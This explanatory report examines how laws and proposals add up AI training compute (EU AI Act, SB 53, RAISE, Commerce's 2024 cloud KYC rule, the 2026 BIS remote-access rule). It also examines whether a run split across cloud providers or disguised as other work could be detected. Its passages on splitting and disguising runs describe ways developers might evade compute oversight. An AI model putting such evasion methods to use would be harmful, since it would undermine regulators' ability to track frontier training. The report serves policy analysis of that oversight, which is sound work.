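These thresholds apply to totals, so someone has to decide which computing use counts. Suppose a developer trains one model using 4 × 10²⁵ operations on chips rented from Provider A, 4 × 10²⁵ on chips rented from Provider B and 3 × 10²⁵ in its own data center. (10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.) The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. That would exceed a legal threshold of 10²⁶, although each provider supplied less than half the threshold amount.

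### Laws that count by model

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to add up all the computing power that goes into each model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or calculations on numbers with decimals (European Commission, 2025). The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks. According to one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the total includes compute used for fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and for generating artificial training data, if these are meant to improve the model before release.

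The number of accounts or providers does not affect this total, and there is no aggregation window. If the developer trains the model for three months, stops for a year and then resumes, it adds together the computing power used in both periods.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It must also explain how it estimated the compute. The law firm Freshfields notes that notice can be due before training ends if the developer can reasonably foresee passing the threshold. This resembles the "reason to know" standard for sellers more than the knowledge standard for banks, but it can apply before the threshold is reached, while no CTR or Form 8300 is due on cash that hasn't arrived.

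Developers often make smaller versions of a finished model, either by training a small model on a large one's output (distillation) or by storing the model's numbers less precisely (quantization). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that, under the guidelines, the original's compute also counts toward the smaller version's total. This also applies to a lower threshold in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations and can generate, for example, language. A small language model distilled with 10²² operations from one that took 10²⁴ is therefore general-purpose.

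The count becomes less complete when another company modifies the model. Under the 2025 guidelines, that company generally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which puts the threshold at 10²⁵. One company fine-tunes it with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and a second company then fine-tunes the result with the same amount. Together they add 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but neither seems to have to count the other's share.

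The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission the power to fine developers from August 2026.

California's SB 53 has a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

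The total includes the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 and fine-tunes it with 2 × 10²⁵ in 2028, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the model passes the threshold in 2028. A seller counting cash for Form 8300, by contrast, would stop including the first payment after twelve months.

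The statute refers to modifications that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. This clearly covers a company that fine-tunes its own model, but it is less clear how a company should count computing power when it fine-tunes someone else's. If the original training counts toward the second company's total, that company needs to know how much computing power the training used, which perhaps only the original developer knows.

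SB 53 combines the revenue of companies under common ownership, but not their compute. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ figure. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. It applied to developers that had spent a total of over $100 million on compute to train such models, so it added up spending across models as well as operations within one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

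### A bank's checks for cloud customers

Egan and Heim would have compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, add up their customers' use. They modeled their proposal on banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify clients' identities. No government has adopted the scheme as they wrote it, but it is the clearest account of how a provider might count use.

A provider bills by the chip-hour and knows which chips it rented out, so it can convert a customer's bill into operations:

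*operations = chips × seconds × operations per second at full speed × share of full speed achieved*

Take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and that training keeps 40% busy. A customer who rents 30,000 of them for 97 days uses

30,000 × (97 × 86,400) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations.

The bill shows about 70 million chip-hours, but not that the chips ran at 40% of full speed, which depends on the customer's software. A provider that assumed full speed would get 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Egan and Heim add that a developer's total use can be two to four times what training takes, because developers also experiment and refine. A provider's figure for one customer can therefore overstate the computing used for training, even though it leaves out whatever the customer rents elsewhere.

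Under the proposal, the provider would track this running total, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. When the customer reached the threshold, the provider would have to complete its identity checks or cut off access. It would report customers to the government only if they fit a "high-risk" profile, for example because they were on a US trade blacklist or had unclear funding. Passing the threshold would thus lead the provider to investigate the customer, whereas a bank must file a CTR on every customer above $10,000 unless an exemption applies.

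Egan and Heim expect providers to catch one entity that acts as several customers, as providers probably do already to enforce their terms of service. The provider would also identify the customer's beneficial owners and anyone the customer sublets the computing power to. Egan and Heim hoped that the ownership register FinCEN was about to open would help with shell companies. FinCEN has since exempted all companies formed in the United States, so the register can no longer provide most of that help.

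Egan and Heim are less precise about what the total belongs to, which is a customer in some passages and a "project" in others. The difference matters because customers also rent chips to run finished models, a use that their proposal leaves out. If the total belonged to the customer, a company that kept 1,000 of the same chips 40% busy answering users' questions would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 290 days without training anything. Since the proposal sets no date on which the count restarts, nearly any steady customer would eventually pass the threshold, as would the café depositing $300 a day if its deposits were added up indefinitely.

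Egan and Heim expect that most customers will use either far less computing power than the threshold or far more, so few will come near it by accident. That argument was more convincing in 2023, when very few companies needed thousands of chips at a time, than it is now.

The proposal goes further than the cash rules in covering use at several providers. Egan and Heim warn that a developer might divide a large project into pieces that each fall below the threshold. They compare this to structuring cash transactions, so it can be called compute structuring. They want providers to share information to find customers who do this. (They say the 2001 PATRIOT Act made structuring cash a crime, but Congress had done that in 1986.)

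Competitors that share customer information may break antitrust law, so the proposal asks the government for guidance or legislation. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. If A and B found the developer from the earlier example this way, they could add the 4 × 10²⁵ operations it ran with each of them to get 8 × 10²⁵, but they would miss the 3 × 10²⁵ it ran in its own data center. Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme might later extend to in-house computing.

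### Commerce's proposed rule of 2024

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would have required US cloud companies ("infrastructure as a service" providers) to identify foreign customers and report certain training runs by foreigners. It did not cover accounts whose customer and beneficial owners were all US persons, so it would not apply to the developer in the example if that developer were American.

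Before opening an account, the provider would verify a foreign customer's identity and record how the customer paid and which internet addresses it used. It would also identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer, the same threshold banks use, or had substantial control over it. Customers would have to tell the provider when they added beneficial owners, and the provider would have to recheck its information periodically, which is more than banks must now do routinely.

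The reporting duty covered any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The provider had 15 calendar days to report the customer, the estimated number of operations and the expected dates of the run. The deadline and most of the first quoted phrase also appear in the CTR rule. But the CTR rule requires adding up multiple transactions, while Commerce's text had no clause on adding up a customer's use across accounts or providers. It also left the technical definition of a large model to later guidance.

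The broad words "could result" might have had some of the same effect. Suppose a foreign developer plans a covered model and rents half the computing power from each of two providers. A provider that knew about the whole plan could hardly claim that its half would not result in the training of the model, but one that knew only about its own half would see a smaller project and have nothing to report. Commerce also gives an example in which a US company agrees to train a model that does not meet the technical conditions, then learns during training that it will, which makes the transaction reportable.

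The answer therefore depended on what the provider knew. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) explains that "knowledge" included awareness that something was highly probable, and that the government could infer this awareness from willful blindness. Unlike Treasury's definition for banks, it didn't include information that existing systems could have brought together. A provider whose billing software could match two accounts, but whose staff never ran the search, would have had a better defense than a bank in the same position.

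In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the i2Coalition, an industry group of cloud and hosting companies, asked for more certainty, arguing that a provider should be able to rely on its customers' certifications about their AI models. This has some logic, because only the customer is sure to know what it is training and with how much compute. But it would have made the provider's report only as reliable as what the customer told it, as with the ownership forms that companies give their banks.

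Resellers received more attention than split accounts. A foreign company that resold a US provider's computing power would have to identify its own customers and report covered training runs to the provider within 15 days. The provider would pass the reports on to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. This arrangement resembles the money transmitter with two agents, except that FinCEN assumed the transmitter knew about both $7,000 payments, while a reseller would report only a transaction that it knew to be covered. If one customer rented half of the computing power it needed from each of two resellers, the training reports might never link the two halves.

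The proposal did give providers a reason to share data with each other. A provider with a good program against abuse could ask to be exempted from the identity checks, though not from reporting training runs. In deciding, Commerce would consider, among other things, whether the provider had joined a consortium for privacy-preserving data sharing.

As of early December 2026, Commerce doesn't appear to have finalized or withdrawn the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a text collected in March 2025. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump issued one in January 2021, on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, and revoked the other, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025. The reports on training runs would be harder to revive than the rest of the proposal because they came from Biden's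 order.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Commerce has since acted on cloud computing through export controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could therefore rent them in a third country. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS announced a rule to close this route.

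The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how fast chips can calculate.

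TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For the 16-bit operations common in training, the limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷.

This is a limit on capacity, so it has no aggregation window. A customer could rent chips just below the limit indefinitely. Running at 40% of full speed, those chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 386 days.

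The rule adds up computing power across data centers if they are "linked", meaning networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Two linked data centers with computing power of 11,000,000 each would total 22,000,000 and exceed the limit, while the same two would stay below it if they were separate. An operator can therefore change the total by connecting its data centers differently. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether the rule might combine them.

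It is also stricter than FinCEN about ownership. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, however independently the subsidiary operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already used this test for chip sales, as it confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

It is less clear whether the rule adds different customers together. Morrison Foerster describes computing power provided to "companies" from the listed countries, while the other law firm's alert refers to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 2,000,000 at one data center, the data center would exceed the limit under the first reading but be far below it under the second. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster names how the rule adds up computing power as a key issue to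 raise.

The rule controls which data centers may receive chips and whom they may serve. It doesn't look like a replacement for the 2024 proposal, under which Commerce would have learned which foreigners were training large models.

### The developer's total and the provider's share

The instruments that deal with training make these choices:

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Egan and Heim | Commerce, 2024 |
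|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Developer | Developer | Compute provider | Compute provider and its foreign resellers |
| What is added | Operations used to train one model | The same, including later modifications | Operations that a customer rents | No stated total |
| Aggregation window | None | None | None stated | None stated |
| Whose use counts together | Everyone's, if it trained the model | The developer's, and perhaps an earlier developer's | One customer's, including accounts under other names | A foreign person's, if the provider knows of the connection |
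| When the duty begins | The model reaches the threshold or the developer expects it to | The developer passes the threshold, or starts training and intends to | The customer reaches the threshold | The provider knows that a covered model could result |

A developer can count computing power by model because it plans the training run, pays every bill and keeps the model at the end. The contractor can likewise count a year's cash installments together because he has the contract for the kitchen. A provider, like a bank, has an exact record of what passed through its own accounts but learns the purpose only if the customer tells it.

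The comparison with the contractor fails in one respect, because a developer reports itself and takes on burdensome duties as a result, while the contractor reports his customer and loses little. The developer also has some freedom in estimating how much computing power it used, such as when deciding whether a failed experiment contributed to the model. A small, little-known developer could avoid reporting altogether.

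The provider's count can be useful even though it is incomplete. If the developer in the example declared only 3 × 10²⁵ operations, Provider A's records of 4 × 10²⁵ would give a regulator reason to ask what the other 1 × 10²⁵ were for. The developer might answer, perhaps truthfully, that it had used A's chips to run older models. But the regulator would at least know about the developer and be able to question it. Egan and Heim give this as one of the main benefits of their scheme.

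No rule in force requires anyone other than the developer to add up the computing power used to train a model at several providers. If the developer lies about the total, a regulator would have to work it out from records that each provider holds separately.

### How computing power differs from cash

Providers meter computing power automatically, and nobody can rent a chip without an account and a way to pay, so there is no equivalent of the courier who brings $6,000 to each of two tellers. Banks complained in 1987, and again to GAO, about burdens such as buying systems to match transactions and asking strangers for their names. Most of these burdens would be small for a cloud company that only had to total its own customers' use. But providers can't tell from metering what the chips were doing, and some sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look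 at a customer's data.

Large training runs also take weeks or months. A window of one business day would be nearly useless, because the 97-day run in the earlier calculation uses only about 1% of the threshold a day. But a long run gives a provider more time to respond than a bank has. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would come around days 49 and 78, while the provider could still ask questions or cut off access.

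Finally, a large training run is hard to hide. Egan and Heim note that developers prefer to train on thousands of chips in one closely connected cluster, and that customers usually have to request that many in advance. They estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for a large training run, and only a minority of those hold AI chips. An inspector can compare a data center's power use with what its operator has declared, but cannot check cash this way.

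Dividing the run would weaken each of these signs, but perhaps not enough to hide the run. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 97-day run costs about $140 million. If the developer split it evenly among ten providers, each would still receive an order worth about $14 million, and Egan and Heim observe that orders of this size usually involve negotiations with a sales team. A $9,000 cash deposit, by contrast, looks like a shop's ordinary takings. Each provider would know that it had a major customer, even if it could not tell from the workload that the customer was also using nine others.

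## Could a training run split across accounts be recognised?

Suppose a developer divides the 97-day training run evenly among ten providers, renting 3,000 chips from each, and no provider knows that the ten orders are for one model. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers and regulators could probably detect this, mostly from records that cloud companies already keep.

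A developer structuring compute this way might run the parts one after another, run them at the same time in different accounts, or disguise the training as other work. Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms for recognizing such runs, but they didn't test either one on real or simulated workloads. Their case for how each would perform depends on their assumptions and arithmetic.

### Five assumptions

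Seferis and Fist assume that:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can train the most advanced models.
2. Providers can record basic measurements of each workload, such as the chips rented, the time, the network traffic and the energy used, without looking at the customer's code or data.
3. Providers verify who their customers are.
4. Providers report large workloads and their owners to one another or to a central body.
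5. A developer wants to finish its model within a reasonable time.

Reporting to a central body is the furthest of these from current practice. Seferis and Fist consider it technically easy because the providers have the data. They consider it politically hard, though, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a procedure. They suggest that providers could protect privacy by reporting customer identifiers instead of legal names.

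The calculation depends most on the assumption about time. A large training run typically takes about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist assume that no developer will accept more than about 18 months. They aim to slow secret training rather than make it impossible, and they count it as success if an evader needs three years or more, because other developers' models will be far ahead by then and regulators will have had time to react.

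### Sorting workloads and adding them up

One algorithm sorts individual workloads. If the customer declares that it is training a model, the provider accepts this. Otherwise the provider checks the workload against three thresholds:

- the total number of operations
- the number of operations per second
- the bandwidth between servers, which matters because large training runs usually need very fast connections

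A workload counts as "training" if it reaches all three thresholds, "potentially training" if it reaches one or two, and "non-training" if it reaches none. Where the law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest using 10²⁴ for this check, since several smaller workloads may belong to one run. That is 1% of the legal threshold, equivalent to requiring banks to record every cash transaction of $100 or more.

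The other algorithm takes one customer's identity and gathers that customer's possible training workloads. It adds together workloads that ran one after another. It also adds together workloads that ran at the same time, but only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then it combines the two kinds. If a group of workloads performs *N* operations in *t* seconds, the algorithm marks the customer for inspection when

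*N* ≥ 10²⁶ or *N* ÷ *t* ≥ *R*.

*R* is a rate limit. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that nobody could train a frontier model below it in less than three to four years. They don't calculate it, but for a threshold of 10²⁶ and three years it is

*R* = 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 365 × 86,400) ≈ 1.06 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

### A speed limit instead of a window

A bank totals a customer's cash transactions for each business day, so the customer can hold back some cash until the next day. A developer can't get around the rate limit by waiting, because the algorithm examines every interval between the start of the developer's first workload and the end of the last one. If the developer trains quickly for a month and then pauses for a month, the busy month still exceeds the limit. If it always stays below the limit, it needs more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

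The rate limit also makes it almost unnecessary to add up successive workloads. Their average speed can't exceed that of the fastest one, so a run that reaches 10²⁶ operations in less than three years must include at least one workload that exceeds the limit by itself. This matters because the algorithm's input lists only workloads that are running or booked, and might therefore omit a part that had already finished.

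The CTR threshold is also a kind of rate, at $10,000 per business day. But someone who deposits $9,000 on each of 250 business days deposits $2.25 million in a year, and the delay does him little harm, whereas a developer that trains slowly ends up with an outdated model. The rate limit therefore works only if developers want current models, and one that was content with an old model could train slowly enough to stay under it.

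Take a chip with a full speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Seferis and Fist count "theoretical" operations, which presumably means that every chip counts at full speed. A provider can calculate this without knowing how efficiently the customer's software runs. On that basis the limit is about 1,060 chips:

| One customer's workloads | Operations | Operations per second | Inspect? |
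|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 chips for 97 days | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | Yes |
| Two simultaneous workloads of 700 chips each for 100 days, exchanging a lot of data | 1.2 × 10²⁵ together | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ together | Yes |
| The same two workloads, exchanging little data | 6 × 10²⁴ each | 7 × 10¹⁷ each | No |
| 500 chips answering users' questions for three years | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | No |
| 1,100 chips for one hour | 4 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | Yes |

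The top row shows one provider's share when the run is divided among ten. Each provider would flag the developer for inspection from its own records, before anyone compared the ten orders. The developer would have to divide the run among 29 providers to keep every share below the limit. The assumptions about providers come from *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which Fist co-wrote. It calls even finding more than ten providers with enough capacity "a formidable challenge".

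A weakness of that argument is that more companies could host a small share of a run than could host a whole one, because a provider can rent out 1,000 chips without being able to train a frontier model. The reporting system would have to include these smaller providers too.

The bottom row is a false alarm that would be easy to avoid. An hour on 1,100 chips uses about 1/25,000 of the legal threshold, but the rate test has no minimum duration. If the algorithm also required 10²⁴ operations before an inspection, a customer who used chips at exactly the limit for less than 11 days would not be inspected.

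### How many ordinary customers would exceed the limit?

Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer of them to reach the limit. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at full speed, and about 420 of them are enough.

Nobody seems to have published a count of cloud customers by size, but the world's stock of chips gives a ceiling. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Dividing that by the number of chips at the limit gives the largest number of customers who could have reached it at once. The table shows how this changes with the shortest time in which a run below the limit could reach 10²⁶ operations:

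| Shortest time to 10²⁶ | Operations per second | H100 chips | GB200 chips | Most customers at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1.16 × 10¹⁹ | 11,600 | 4,600 | 1,400 |
| 18 months | 2.11 × 10¹⁸ | 2,100 | 850 | 7,400 |
| Three years | 1.06 × 10¹⁸ | 1,060 | 420 | 14,900 |
| Four years | 7.93 × 10¹⁷ | 790 | 320 | 19,800 |

The true numbers are certainly much lower, because the biggest companies use far more chips than the minimum. For example, a single data center can hold about 300,000 H100-equivalents. But the stock of chips has grown since the estimate. For the three-year limit, hundreds of customers seems a safer guess than dozens, and thousands wouldn't be surprising.

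Many of the customers marked for inspection wouldn't be training anything. A workload that exceeds the rate limit counts as potential training even if it only answers users' questions, so any company with a popular AI service could be marked. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they think missing a dangerous run would be worse, and because few companies can afford to train frontier models. But the limit is so far below the speed of a normal frontier run that it also affects customers who couldn't afford one.

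David Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) describes such a customer. In August 2026, a team of ten began training a language model with 535 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on chips at the cloud provider CoreWeave. The team works for a non-profit, and a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

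Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives the hardware as 11 GB200 systems, which comes to 792 chips. It puts the total at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations over roughly three months, less than 3% of the 10²⁶ threshold. The average speed is

2.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (91 × 86,400) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second,

or about a third of the limit. At full speed, however, the 792 chips could perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, nearly twice the limit. Whether the provider would have to mark this run for inspection therefore depends on whether it counts what the chips did or what they could have done. An inspection would be short, since the team publishes its code, data recipe and progress as it goes. A company with trade secrets would find it more of a burden.

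A lower legal threshold would make the problem worse. At the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the three-year limit would be about 42 GB200 chips. These chips come in racks of 72, so a customer with one rack would exceed the limit.

Better training methods have a similar effect. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to about a third of the previous year's figure. If regulators lowered the 10²⁶ threshold at that pace, it would be 27 times lower after three years. The rate limit would then be about 39 H100 chips, which many university departments could obtain.

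### Whose workloads are they?

The adding algorithm starts with a customer's identity, so someone must first work out which accounts belong to the same customer. The rate limit reduces the need to count over time, but it doesn't connect simultaneous workloads in different names. The bank had the same problem with the man who gave cash to five acquaintances.

Egan and Heim suggest that a government team could make spot checks and investigate customers who might be hiding behind shell companies. This would be hard if thousands of customers were near the limit.

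The report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the more pessimistic assumption that a cloud provider's customers may all be working together for one actor, which is prudent when the suspect could be a government. But adding up every customer's use would put any sizable provider over the limit without showing which customers to inspect.

Data traffic might offer a way between these extremes, because workloads that train one model together have to exchange updates even if their accounts are in different names. Seferis and Fist use such exchanges only to connect workloads that already belong to one customer, but a provider could also use them to find accounts that belong together. It could do this fairly easily among its own customers, but if the accounts are at different providers, each sees data leaving for an outside address and may not know what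 is at the other end.

The algorithm can also combine unrelated workloads, because it adds up successive workloads without checking whether they contribute to the same model. If the laboratories of a large university shared one account, the algorithm would count their separate projects as a single training run, much as a courier's deposits for two shops end up in one CTR.

### A central body for computing power

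Someone has to compare different providers' records to connect workloads split between them. No institution has to make that comparison for cash split between banks. Seferis and Fist's central body would receive reports on pieces that are much smaller, relative to the threshold, than those reported to FinCEN.

The body would also need to recognize when the same customer appears in two providers' reports. Replacing names with identifiers protects privacy, but if each provider assigns its own, the body can't tell that customer 417 at one is customer 82 at another. Seferis and Fist don't explain how the identifiers would match. The providers could use a company registration number, though a developer with two companies would have two numbers. The body would then have to decide when companies with one owner count as one customer, a question that FinCEN leaves to each bank.

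Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, are more doubtful than Seferis and Fist. They think comparing data volumes and internet addresses might reveal a run divided among providers, but that this will be difficult unless the providers share information. They also think work on identity checks and monitoring is too slow to keep up with the risk. Egan is not hostile to such checks, having co-written the 2023 proposal for them.

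*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical methods, reaches a similar conclusion. Ansari rates a provider's billing records and technical data as usable now, but notes that they don't cover other providers or computers that a developer owns. Chips that counted their own operations could fill both gaps. Ansari cites estimates that these chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use.

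### Telling training from other work

If a provider could reliably tell training from other work, it could avoid inspecting most companies that only run finished models. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that classifiers had reached 95% accuracy with cooperative users, but that nobody had systematically tested them against users who disguised their work.

Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine built-in readings from Nvidia chips every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings don't reveal the model or its data. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip.

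They then tried 20 kinds of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. To simulate an unfamiliar disguise, they tested the classifier on each kind after training it only on the others. It recognized 92.2% on average. The rate fell to between 43% and 87% against disguises by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. When several chips trained a model together, it recognized at least 99.6%.

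These are good results, but the largest machines in the experiment had eight chips, and a frontier run uses thousands. The false-alarm rate is also higher than it looks. The classifier wrongly identified about 3.1% of the 30-second periods without training. If these errors were independent, the chance of at least one in 100 periods, or 50 minutes, would be

1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

In reality the errors probably cluster in certain workloads, but a provider would still have to judge a customer on many periods together.

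Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a sensor outside the chip because someone who controls the computer could forge the chip's own readings. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 kinds of other work. Their classifier distinguished between training models, running finished models and doing non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

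They also recorded 680 samples of training in disguise. After learning from the other disguises, the classifier recognized three of the four kinds at least 99% of the time. It recognized the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The method needs physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site, and Gargiulo and Kulp tried it on only one chip.

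Forged readings are a smaller problem when a customer splits a training run among cloud providers, because each provider controls its computers and takes the readings itself. They matter more when the suspect owns the data center.

Rahman and Tajdari seem to overstate their case when they argue that Seferis and Fist's defense fails if customers can hide training from the provider. The sorting algorithm uses a workload's size and speed, and a disguise can add activity but can't remove the operations that training needs. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, the disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a disguised run would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as much computing. It would be harder to identify as training but easier to notice as a large workload. A good classifier would mainly reduce the number of innocent customers inspectors have to visit.

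### Training that needs little communication

According to Seferis and Fist, their method would fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently, because the parts would exchange too little data for the algorithm to connect them. Each part might then stay below the rate limit, as in the example with two workloads of 700 chips.

They considered this unlikely for frontier models. Experiments had already cut communication about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters on a few dozen chips. They argued that even a 1,000-fold cut would leave a large and regular flow of data between the parts of a frontier run. Kryś and colleagues, however, think a developer could probably obscure the regular pattern. They conclude that parallel splitting has become much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

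The experiments have since grown considerably. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report training a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, with participants who could join and leave freely. It learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Seferis and Fist use the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, which gives

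6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

That total is about 0.5% of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Agora* (2026) describes a much smaller run, in which 330 contributing machines, most of them with consumer chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The same method of estimation gives 2.6 × 10²² operations for this run.

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest runs of this kind used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models. The computing they used had been growing about 20-fold a year, against five-fold for frontier training. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that such projects can gather enough chips this decade. Spreading the work also makes training less efficient, and a rough extrapolation suggests that a run on 10,000 machines would need six times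 as many operations for the same result.

*Beyond Training* (2026) goes further, warning that training spread over many machines can make each one look as if it is doing non-AI work. This is plausible if the observer looks for a large concentration of power use or network traffic. It is less convincing if a provider can take readings from the chips themselves, since both classifiers usually recognized training on a single chip. But nobody seems to have tested the classifiers on a run spread across the internet.

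The rate limit is hard to apply to these projects for a different reason. The largest network that Epoch AI found was running at about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 85% of the three-year limit, and has probably grown since. But its computing power comes from many separate participants. In the Covenant run, each participant was expected to bring at least eight chips, around 2% of the limit. An algorithm that starts from one customer's identity doesn't work here because there is no single customer, even though the project is public and nobody is hiding anything.
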